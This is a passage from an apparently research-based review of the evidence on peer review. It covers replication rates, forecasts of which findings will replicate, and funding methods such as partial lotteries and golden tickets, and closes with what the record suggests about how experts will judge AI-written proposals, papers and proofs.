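More surprising findings replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24 between surprise and success. This would correspond to success rates of very roughly 27% for the more surprising half of the studies and 45% for the less surprising half. The strength of the original statistical evidence predicted success somewhat better. The experience and expertise of the original team had almost no relation to success, so reviewers would have gained little by trusting well-known names.

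The link between surprise and replication is fairly weak. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, analysed the same ratings together with citations and institutional prestige. Surprise had the clearest relation to replication, but their preferred statistical test was inconclusive about whether that relation exists.

If the link is real, the reasoning Azoulay and Greenblatt used for risky grants applies in reverse. If reviewers had demanded much stronger evidence for surprising findings, the ones they accepted should have replicated about as often as the rest. The lower rate suggests that reviewers did not ask for enough extra evidence. It does not show that they asked for less than usual, because holding every paper to the same standard would also produce a lower rate for surprising findings.

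The largest recent results come from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Under 12 other definitions of success, the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%, so no single figure is definitive. Rates were fairly similar across the six disciplines, so the problem is probably not limited to psychology.

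In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% led to the opposite conclusion. Reviewers normally see only the analysis the authors chose, so they cannot easily tell which results depend on that choice.

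### Citations to papers that did not replicate

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) suggests that reviewers knowingly relax their standards for interesting results. The study examined 80 papers from three replication projects, covering psychology, economics, and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Only 12% of the later papers that cited a failed study acknowledged the failure.

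The press release mistakenly turned 153 more citations into "153 times more", as Ting and Gelman discuss in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post named after the study. They also object to labelling a paper replicable or not based on whether one new study passed a threshold. A reader of the post offered a simpler explanation for the citation gap, which is that strange results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention. The gap could therefore appear even if reviewers treated every paper alike.

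Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that they could not test their explanation, partly because they had no data on rejected papers. The citation gap may also not be general, since it was small and not statistically significant in the psychology project alone. Dougherty and Horne found no sign that citations predicted the outcome of 190 replication attempts. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, also found no relation between citations and replicability, although they found that papers with more media attention were more likely to fail. But their replicability estimates came from a machine-learning model, and *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* reports that the model's training data contained duplicates and that its estimates varied with writing style.

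Failed replications seem to reduce citations eventually. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) followed 228 papers and estimated an average decline of 14% over 14 years, with the decline growing over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found no significant change, but they could follow papers for only a few years after the replications.

### Whether people can tell in advance

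Reviewers could be blamed more for accepting unreliable findings if experts can recognise such findings. Researchers have tested whether they can with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price is a forecast. Across four market studies covering 103 replications, the markets were right 73% of the time and surveys of similar experts slightly less often (Twardy, 2021). A simple model based on the original studies' p-values, which measure statistical evidence, did nearly as well as the markets.

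The SCORE forecasts were similar. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports that markets correctly predicted 73% of 37 replications, and groups that used structured discussion correctly predicted 68%. Another recent paper, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker result, with a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes. The correlation for survey answers was 0.26, which could be due to chance.

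Experience may not help much. When beginners and experienced forecasters judged claims from research done hurriedly during a crisis, the beginners classified 69% correctly and the experienced forecasters 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. People without specialist training can apparently recognise some implausible claims, although these beginners used a structured procedure and were not a sample of the general public.

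Automated forecasts have been less reliable. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found that three systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median accuracy of entries in a later public contest rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy argue that reviewers must have noticed the weak papers, because experts have successfully forecast which results would replicate. But forecasters answer a direct question about replication, whereas reviewers have to judge importance, originality and presentation at the same time. They may never have considered whether the result would hold up.

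Using such forecasts to reject papers would also exclude sound work. Suppose half of a journal's submissions would replicate, and forecasters classify 73% of each half correctly. If the journal rejected every paper they doubted, the share of its papers that replicate would rise from 50% to 73%, but it would turn away 27% of the sound papers. Forecasters have good reason to doubt surprising claims, so many of the sound papers rejected would probably be surprising ones, and the filter would create its own novelty penalty.

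### How this fits with a novelty penalty

Reviewers could accept surprising findings too easily and still penalise novel work. They may welcome a surprise that comes from familiar methods but resist work that challenges the framework of their field. For example, a psychologist who reports an unexpected influence on behaviour, using a standard experiment and statistical test, gives reviewers little to object to. Wegener, by contrast, asked geologists to abandon assumptions they used in their daily work when he proposed continental drift, and many of them thought his way of arguing was unscientific.

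Bem's paper supports the part of this explanation about methods, since he deliberately copied classic experiments. But his paper and the arsenic paper fit badly with the idea that reviewers resist challenges to a framework. Reviewers accepted both, though each contradicted more basic science than the bacterial theory of ulcers did. Journals also published sea-floor spreading and quasicrystals, though some had rejected earlier versions. Reviewers may therefore care more about whether the methods are familiar than whether the conclusion threatens established theory. The stage of review probably matters too, because all of these papers reported or explained finished observations, which can persuade a sceptic more easily than a proposal can.

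Dougherty and Horne suggest that prominent journals accept weaker evidence when results are novel. Surprising findings were slightly more common in journals with high impact factors, where the statistical evidence was also slightly weaker. But the estimated probability that a reported effect was real fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87 across the range of impact factors, so any such leniency was small on average. A preference for new results can also leave errors uncorrected. Zimmer (2026) describes how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell failed to reproduce an AI paper's results, and a journal rejected her report for lack of novelty.

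No study has directly tested whether reviewers treat surprising results and challenges to a framework differently. To test this, researchers would need rejected as well as accepted manuscripts, with separate ratings of how surprising each result was, how far it departed from accepted theory and how sound its methods were. The replication projects lack these data for rejected papers, so the explanation, though plausible, rests mostly on a few famous cases.

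In those cases, how strongly scientists reacted was a poor guide to who was right. The psychologist Ray Hyman called Bem's paper "pure craziness", and the bacterial theory of ulcers had met similar ridicule, but other researchers' tests supported only the ulcer theory.

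## Lotteries, funding of people and other remedies

To protect unusual research, some funders draw lots, some fund promising scientists instead of projects, and some let one reviewer overrule a panel. Nearly all of these methods change which projects win money, but there is much less evidence that they lead to better science. The best of that evidence comes from programs that fund scientists instead of projects.

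### How partial lotteries work

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The main argument for this is that panels cannot reliably rank good proposals. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them. At one NIH institute, the rankings of 6,873 funded grants hardly predicted which ones would produce a highly cited paper. When a grant that produced one was compared with a grant that did not, the panel had ranked the successful grant higher only about 52% of the time. But panels had rated all these grants well enough to fund, so they may still be good at recognising weak proposals.

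New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for potentially transformative research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the process in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Three panel members read each application without seeing the applicant's name and vote on whether it is potentially transformative and viable. Applications with at least two yes votes each get a random number from a spreadsheet, and the council funds those with the lowest numbers until the money runs out.

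Between 2013 and 2019 the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications, while only 30 were eliminated by the draw. In 2016 and 2018 every application that passed the panel won a grant, so the draw had no effect. A lottery cannot help a novel proposal that reviewers have already rejected.

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany used both a jury and a lottery in its "Experiment!" programme for risky ideas. From 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation then entered all the fundable proposals, including the jury's choices, in a lottery and drew the same number again.

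Since 2021, the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has been able to draw lots when the funding line runs through a group of equally good proposals, according to its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. This leaves much less to chance than a draw among all proposals above a threshold, which *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out can pick a weaker proposal over a clearly stronger one. But the Swiss method also gives less protection against a novelty penalty, because a novel proposal must score close to the funding line to enter the draw.

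The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small research grants by lottery in 2022. About 60% of applications pass its quality threshold and enter the draw.

### Effects on fairness and cost

Lotteries have changed who wins funding. After the Volkswagen Foundation introduced its draw, the share of winning proposals submitted by women rose from one in six to one in four, as Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. The draw seems to have helped early-career researchers, among whom there are more women. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) adds that more projects from small subject areas won.

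The share of British Academy awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so the change came mostly from who applied. They still won a slightly smaller share of awards than of applications. A fair draw could cause this gap only by chance, so it may arise when assessors apply the quality threshold.

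The savings are less certain. A panel that only has to decide which proposals are fundable can skip the long argument over how to rank them. But 75% of the New Zealand applicants who answered a survey said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent on their application, probably because they still had to persuade a panel. The British Academy's scheme now attracts over 1,100 applications a round, up from about 600. If each takes as long to write as it used to, applicants now spend far more time in total.

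The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, a German funder, tried to reduce that cost by holding the lottery before peer review. Applicants sent only an outline of up to 1,500 characters for the draw. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025) reports that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter. The researchers compared the scheme before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. A lottery at this stage also does not stop reviewers from penalising the novel ideas that are drawn.

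Applicants mostly accept lotteries, though their views depend on whether they won funding. In New Zealand, 63% of respondents thought a lottery was acceptable for Explorer Grants, but 40% thought so for other grants. Among applicants who knew their result, 78% of winners approved, compared with 44% of those the panel had turned down.

### Effects on quality and novelty

Knoke reports that 60% of the projects chosen by the jury at the Volkswagen Foundation led to publications, as did 60% of those chosen by lottery, and that the two groups had similar numbers of patent applications. This is weak evidence that the draw did little harm. The whole programme funded only 183 projects, so each group had fewer than about 90, and the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Whether a project publishes anything is also a poor measure of success for a programme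 seeking breakthroughs.

A lottery gives researchers a good comparison group, because only luck separates winners from losers. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, reports a study that followed 88 New Zealand applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a plausible range from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. The study tested whether winning money helps and did not compare the projects a lottery chooses with those a panel would choose.

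The most direct evidence on novelty comes from 1000 Ideas, an Austrian Science Fund programme for radical research. Its jury, which does not see applicants' names, chooses some winners outright and puts other fundable proposals into a draw. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) measured how widely the references in each applicant's earlier papers ranged across fields. Among applications that never entered the draw, those with a range one standard deviation wider were 2 percentage points less likely to win. That is a large difference when only about 7.5% of applications succeed, and it suggests that even a programme for unconventional ideas may disadvantage some unconventional scientists.

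Among applications in the draw, the same difference was associated with a 10.5-point higher chance of winning (standard error 5.1). This is probably a fluke, since a fair draw cannot favour anyone, although Vingre and colleagues conclude that the lottery increases the chances of applicants with more novel records. The same analysis found that applicants in the draw with more highly cited papers were much less likely to win, which a fair draw cannot explain either. According to the evaluation, few proposals reached the draw. At most, a lottery can remove a penalty that reviewers would otherwise impose at that stage.

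The jury may not have been avoiding risky ideas. In a survey, 57% of applicants who won outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those who entered the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. Only 30 outright winners and 39 draw entrants answered, so the gap between those two groups could be due to chance.

Vingre and colleagues also compared what winners and unfunded applicants published afterwards. Winners began citing a wider range of fields, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but the study detected no change in the citations they received, their disruption scores or the novelty of their text. Winners' citation results varied more than those of scientists with the fund's ordinary grants. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre takes this as a sign that the programme selects for "productive uncertainty". But the results of unfunded applicants varied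 almost as much as winners' (a standard deviation of 2.97, compared with 3.01 for winners and 2.45 for ordinary grants), so the programme may mostly attract scientists whose results vary a lot.

### Funding people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US charity, chooses biomedical scientists and supports them for several years at a time. These scientists can change direction without asking permission, and an early failure does not usually end their funding. Scientists who rely on NIH grants have to propose specific projects, and their chances of renewal tend to fall if they leave their earlier line of work.

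In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared Howard Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had ordinary NIH grants. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the investigators before their appointment, then compared changes in the two groups' output. The appointment was associated with about 40% more papers and nearly twice as many papers among the most cited 1%. Investigators also produced more papers that were cited less than their own least cited earlier work. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can increase the rate of exceptional work.

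The problem is that the institute tries to choose scientists who are about to do outstanding work, and its judges may notice promise that does not show in a publication record. Matching scientists on past papers cannot control for such promise. The increase in flops is some reassurance, because rising stars should have more successes but not more flops. However, scientists who publish more papers tend to have more of both.

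The institute also provides generous funding and great prestige, so the study cannot separate the effects of money and reputation from the effects of patience and freedom. Choosing people may not avoid a novelty penalty either. The European and Swiss studies described earlier found that scientists with novel records were less likely to win grants, after adjustments. A funder that chooses people by reputation could repeat that bias, and it would last for years instead of for one project.

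### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish private foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme one per round since 2017. The published study of the scheme used interviews and surveys about how grantees saw risk, so it does not show whether the reviewers chose well.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to try golden tickets. In a September 2026 letter, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) wrote that the tickets would let reviewers champion exceptional proposals that might be rejected when a panel seeks consensus. The agency also plans to develop new measures of novelty. Reviewers would probably have many opportunities to use a ticket. In one Swiss call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who scored them above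 the funding line.

Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers rejected by the machine-learning conference ICLR between 2017 and 2024. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers in several ways and selected the top papers, up to a number equal to 10% of that year's acceptances. Wang then compared their citations over two years with those of papers drawn at random from the same pool. To find papers with only one enthusiastic reviewer, Wang used the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers.

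| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One unusual enthusiast | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Papers selected by average score therefore did 7.75 percentiles better (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09) than papers selected because one reviewer was enthusiastic, which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery. Wang also matched papers that had the same average score and number of reviewers. Those that at least one reviewer scored above the estimated acceptance line were cited no more than the others.

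This is good evidence that one reviewer's enthusiasm adds little to an average score as a predictor of early citations, but weaker evidence about real golden tickets. The adjustment removes what the average score predicts, whereas a reviewer with a ticket could choose a paper that colleagues also liked fairly well. The second row of the table may be closer to what such a reviewer would do, and its result is nearly as good as the first row's. Reviewers with only one ticket might also use it carefully, drawing on knowledge that their scores do not express. Some scores may also have been recorded after discussion, when criticism could already have lowered an enthusiast's score.

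Citations may also undervalue the work that golden tickets are supposed to save. Wang counted citations over two or three years, but highly novel papers tend to gain their advantage only from the fourth year. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Wang also compared average citations, while supporters of golden tickets hope for a few exceptional successes that might make up for many failures.

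Evidence from real grants gives some support to funding the runners-up. One NIH institute used stimulus money to fund 165 projects below its usual cut-off, and their citation impact per dollar was not detectably different from that of 458 projects above it. But a funder that moves further down the same ranking keeps any novelty penalty in the scores, so it may fund more research that becomes highly cited without funding more that is unusual.

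### Rewarding disagreement

Another proposal is to give extra credit to projects that divide reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical scientists who had won NIH grants to rank sets of four projects for funding. Each project had a real abstract and 30 invented scores on a nine-point scale. The scientists would accept an average score 0.1 points worse if the variance was 1 higher. If higher scores are better, a project whose reviewers split evenly between 4 and 8, with an average of 6 and a variance of about 4, would rank level with one that everyone scored at 6.4.

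Scientists whose own field was closest to the project had the strongest preference for projects that divided reviewers. This is surprising because specialists were the harshest reviewers in the medical school competition. Perhaps they trust themselves to tell which divisive ideas are good. But when Carson and colleagues cut the budget in a second experiment, participants tended to drop the projects that divided reviewers.

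Using the scientists' preferences would reverse about 5% of funding decisions, or 10% if only the preferences of those closest to the field were used. The choices were hypothetical and no research followed, so the study shows what scientists would fund but not whether their choices would lead to better results. Other evidence gives little reason to expect that they would. Wang describes an analysis of 227 funded applications in which disagreement did not predict citations, although many divisive applications were presumably rejected and therefore not included. Reviewers in the medical school competition and at the 49 journals did not clearly disagree more about novel work, so disagreement is also a poor sign of novelty.

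Funders cannot solve the problem just by adding reviewers. The Volkswagen Foundation recently had applicants each score four or five of one another's proposals. Stafford reports in *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of extra reviews would have produced a stable ranking. Stafford suspects that reviewers apply different standards, with some caring most about methods and others about impact, and suggests asking them only to identify proposals with critical flaws. That might protect novel ideas if reviewers flagged only flaws that would make a project impossible, but it could hurt novel ideas if reviewers treated every doubt as a critical flaw.

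### Letting programme managers decide

Some agencies let one official make the final choice. At ARPA-E, a US government agency for energy research, programme directors read the reviews but do not have to follow them. A 2024 study by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, as summarised by Wang, found that directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative. The projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term.

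The study examined real decisions and their results, so it is better evidence than a survey of preferences. It suggests that a funder can take more risks without obviously worse early results. But a project can meet its early targets without producing anything important, and the study did not compare the directors' choices with other ways of spending the same money. A director can also misjudge a project, and there is no panel to overrule the decision.

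### A form that separates value from likelihood

*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) is a registered trial of a new review form. Reviewers first list a project's possible outcomes, then score the value of each from 0 to 10 and its likelihood from 0 to 100%. These scores give the project's expected value. Reviewers then fill in the usual form and cannot change their earlier answers. Three reviewers were to assess each of 133 proposals with the usual form, and a fourth with the new form. The October 2025 registration contains no results.

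The form requires the calculation that could justify funding a long shot, but its scale may put long shots at a disadvantage. In the example near the start, a safe project had a 60% chance of a result worth 2 units, and a novel one had a 5% chance of a result worth 40. If the larger result scores 10, the smaller one should score only 0.5, which gives expected values of 0.5 for the novel project and 0.3 for the safe one. A reviewer who gave the safe result a 3, which looks more natural, would raise the safe project's expected value to 1.8 and rank it above the novel one.

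The trial also does not assign the new form truly at random, because the last reviewer to join each proposal gets it. Late responders may be busier or less interested than early ones, which could affect their scores.

### Better science or only different choices

Only the Howard Hughes comparison links a remedy to more exceptional research, and how the scientists were selected could explain part of the gain. The comparison reasonably supports funding more scientists this way, but it doesn't show that less carefully chosen scientists with less money would achieve the same gains.

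Partial lotteries have changed who receives grants, with no visible loss of quality in small samples. This supports using them when reviewers cannot tell which proposals are better, but nobody has shown that they produce better or more novel research. ARPA-E's directors also made different choices, with no clear short-term loss. There is no evidence yet on how golden tickets, bonuses for disagreement or the new review form would affect the research produced.

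A convincing test would randomly assign similar proposals to different selection rules and follow the funded projects for ten years or more. Carson and colleagues noted in 2023 that Franzoni and Stephan were running a related experiment on decision rules with the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The NSF has also set up an *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* to test its own funding methods, and the office promises to publish the findings.

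## What this record predicts for expert review of AI science

AI systems now propose research, run experiments, write papers and prove theorems, and experts have to judge the results. The record suggests that experts will be hardest on AI proposals, easier on finished empirical work and easiest on proofs that a computer has checked. Direct tests only partly support this. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AI proposals at least as highly as human ones. Most signs of a penalty come from studies in which people were told that AI had done the work.

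Marking work down because AI produced it is an authorship penalty rather than a novelty penalty. It resembles how reviewers treat unknown authors more than how they treat new ideas. A reviewer could reject a routine paper because an AI system wrote it, or reject a very original one without knowing or caring who wrote it.

### How earlier disputes ended

The table compares five of the cases described earlier. In the last two, reviewers accepted claims that later research did not support.

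| Case | Stage of review | Evidence at first | Author's standing | What ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | Published, then rejected by readers | Matching coasts, fossils and glacial traces, but wrong speeds and forces | Meteorologist new to geology | Magnetic surveys of the sea floor, about 50 years later |
| Ulcer bacteria | Conference rejected it, journal published it | Bacteria found in most ulcer patients | Two little-known doctors | Treatment trials, about ten years later |
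| Quasicrystals | One journal rejected it, another published it | Sharp diffraction spots that other laboratories could reproduce | Little-known discoverer, famous co-author and opponent | Microscope images and larger samples, within a few years |
| Sensing the future | Journal published it | Nine experiments with standard methods | Prominent psychologist | Failed replications |
| Arsenic in DNA | Journal published it | Growth experiments open to contamination | Team with NASA's support | Failed replications |

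Disputes lasted longest when the claim was hard to test. Other laboratories could check quasicrystals quickly, whereas ulcer trials took years and testing continental drift required new instruments. A scientist's standing seems to have mattered less. Despite his fame, Pauling failed to convince the field that quasicrystals were twinned crystals, and Wegener's critics accepted continental drift because of evidence that he had no part in collecting.

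Five famous cases are too few to establish a pattern, and all of them concern finished work. Any prediction about proposals has to come from the grant competitions and funding records.

### Predictions for three kinds of AI work

AI proposals will probably face the largest penalty. When there are no results to assess, reviewers often judge whether a project will succeed by the applicant's record, which an AI system lacks. In the medical school competition, the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, so it should also fall on the most novel AI proposals and affect ordinary ones little.

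Reviewers will probably penalise novelty less, or not at all, in finished empirical work. Editors at the 49 journals favoured unusual combinations of sources, and reviewers accepted Bem's results partly, it seems, because his methods looked familiar. An AI system that has learned from published papers can easily produce a surprising result in a familiar format, so false positives may be as much of a problem as false negatives. But where reviewers have to take the data on trust, they may respond to an AI system's name as earlier reviewers did to Inoua's.

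Computer-checked proofs should meet the least resistance. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program verifies that every step follows from the ones before. Readers then do not have to trust the author, though they can still ask whether the formal statement means what the author says it means and whether the theorem matters.

### Blind comparisons of research ideas

The best-known test of AI proposals is out of date, because it used a 2024 system and current ones are far more capable. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one project idea each, and had a language model write ideas on the same topics. A second program rewrote all the ideas in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time. Then 79 researchers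 wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 |

Only the difference in novelty held up in all the main statistical tests. The overall scores were too close to tell apart, so the AI ideas received no penalty. Reviewers did not seem to dislike novelty either, since novelty scores had a correlation of 0.73 with overall scores. Feasibility scores had almost no correlation with overall scores (0.10), the opposite of what one would expect from the Swedish funder's reviews.

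Several features of the study probably made reviewers more generous than a funding panel. They had no money to award, so they lost nothing by favoring a risky idea. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models that a small team could try within three months, so few can have been as radical as the proposals penalized most in the medical school competition. The human ideas may also have been a weak comparison. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

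A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the reviewers had been right. It randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out within their preferred topics. AI produced 24 of the ideas and people the other 19. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

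| Overall score | Before the work | After the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for AI ideas fell 1.35 points more than scores for human ideas, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Human ideas ended 0.56 points ahead, but this gap is less certain. It was statistically significant when the researchers counted every review separately, but not when they counted each idea once, which is the safer test with so few projects.

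Reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed the method would work. Once they could see results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small or absent improvements. Si and colleagues also found that people carrying out six of the AI ideas had replaced a planned study using human judges with an automated one. This weakened those projects, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

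So the reviewers overrated the AI ideas at the proposal stage. This is the opposite of the prediction, at least for blind review of modest projects, but it fits the broader finding that experts judge finished work on different grounds from proposals. A reviewer who rated the AI ideas harshly in 2024 would have seemed biased then, even though those ratings would have proved fairly accurate a year later.

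A more recent comparison in physics also found no penalty. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written proposals about the same average score, roughly 3.5 out of 5. AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals almost a point higher. One gave them an average of 4.47, compared with 3.59 for the human-written ones, and favored them especially for their clarity and structure. A funder that used AI to screen applications could therefore favor AI-written proposals even if its human reviewers did not.

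### What scientists would adopt

Approving of an idea takes less commitment than working on it for a year. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that commitment by asking scientists about AI hypotheses on the subject of their own recent papers. The researchers invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 of them returned 25,139 sets of ratings. In each set, a scientist rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true a hypothesis was, and how willing they would be to adopt it.

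How likely a hypothesis seemed to be true had the most influence on willingness to adopt it, with a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. On these estimates, a hypothesis that seemed one point less likely to be true would have to seem about two and a half points more novel to make up for it. This reflects caution about risk, but novelty still counted in a hypothesis's favour when the other ratings were equal.

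Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered these less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and the second effect was stronger. An AI idea unlike anything a scientist has thought of therefore starts at a disadvantage, even if the scientist likes novelty. Some of this may be sound judgement, because the scientists had evidence for their own hypotheses and none for the unfamiliar ones.

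Bao and colleagues found that senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they did not rate the ideas' quality lower. This could be an authorship penalty. But the study did not include ideas from other people for comparison, and senior scientists may be just as reluctant to take up a colleague's suggestion.

### AI-written papers at conferences

There is less evidence on complete papers. An AI system called The AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers that its developers submitted to an ICLR workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough to be accepted. This shows that an AI-written paper could pass expert review, but it gives almost no information about how often that would happen. Workshops are also usually easier to get into than the conference itself.

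Larger data sets depend on software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an analysis by Pangram, a company that makes such software. Reviews that appeared to be AI-written scored fully AI-generated papers about a point lower than fully human ones, and scores fell steadily as the share of AI text rose. The AI-generated papers may have scored lower because they were worse. Since these were AI reviews, they are also weak evidence about human experts, and the pattern is the opposite of the one in the AI reviews of physics proposals.

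Human reviewers seem to penalize AI text only in some papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sharma, Joachims and Dean of real conference reviews, which found that people gave weak papers lower scores when they contained detectable AI text but treated strong papers the same either way. Perhaps reviewers forgive AI writing when the science is good, or AI text may be a sign of carelessness mainly in papers that already have other problems.

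Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unequal research by using abstracts. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, they gave researchers either a human-written or an AI-generated abstract to edit for an imaginary conference. Expert reviewers then voted to accept or reject the edited abstracts without knowing their origin, which did not affect the votes. The study tested only writing, since an abstract reveals little about whether the underlying work is sound.

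### Changing only the label

If reviewers treat AI work fairly when they do not know its source, any authorship penalty must come from telling them. Researchers can measure this penalty by keeping the text the same and changing only what they tell reviewers about who wrote it. Leysen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no study that had done this with a paper's AI-use statement and human reviewers. Their own experiment used AI reviewers.

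In one experiment, researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires authors to say how they used AI, and changed only that statement. Six AI reviewers then wrote 23,652 reviews, rating the papers from 0 to 10. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research advice made no detectable difference to the ratings. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, three of the six reviewers gave lower ratings, by between 0.1 and 0.5 points. When it said that AI had done everything, all six gave lower ratings, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points.

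A small drop in rating can change the decision on a paper near the acceptance threshold. A simulated conference accepted the 27.4% of papers that one AI reviewer rated highest. Disclosing the agent's role caused 8 to 18% of the accepted papers to be rejected, not counting those that a second review would have rejected anyway. That range covers the reviewers that clearly lowered their ratings. The effect at a real conference would probably be smaller, because several reviewers and a chair decide together. The most extreme disclosure statement also left out a sentence in which the authors took responsibility for the content, so that omission may explain some of the largest drops.

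Studies of people have used other kinds of text, with mixed results:

- **Student theses:** Hazra and colleagues describe German experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated.
- **Scientific abstracts:** Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, had 69 readers with expertise in machine learning rate human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated abstracts. Those who knew which was which rated all three kinds higher than those who had to guess, as Leysen and colleagues note.
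- **Research blogs:** Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, varied the real and the stated author separately for 366 readers in 11 countries. Readers rated AI-generated posts slightly lower, but an honest AI label roughly cancelled the difference. Both effects were weak enough to be due to chance.
- **Online comments:** In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated comments 0.76 points higher when the label named a human author instead of AI.
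- **Literary stories:** *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that readers chose the AI version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were the wrong way round.
- **Short fiction:** Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable effect of the label on 254 readers' ratings.

An authorship penalty therefore exists in some settings, but nobody knows how large it is when experts review research. In the abstracts study, readers who suspected AI involvement tended to think less of an abstract, yet they could not reliably tell which abstracts involved AI. Suspicion may lower ratings, or readers may decide that an abstract they dislike is AI-generated. If suspicion is the cause, it will also lower ratings for human authors whose prose sounds artificial, and honest disclosure could help everyone else.

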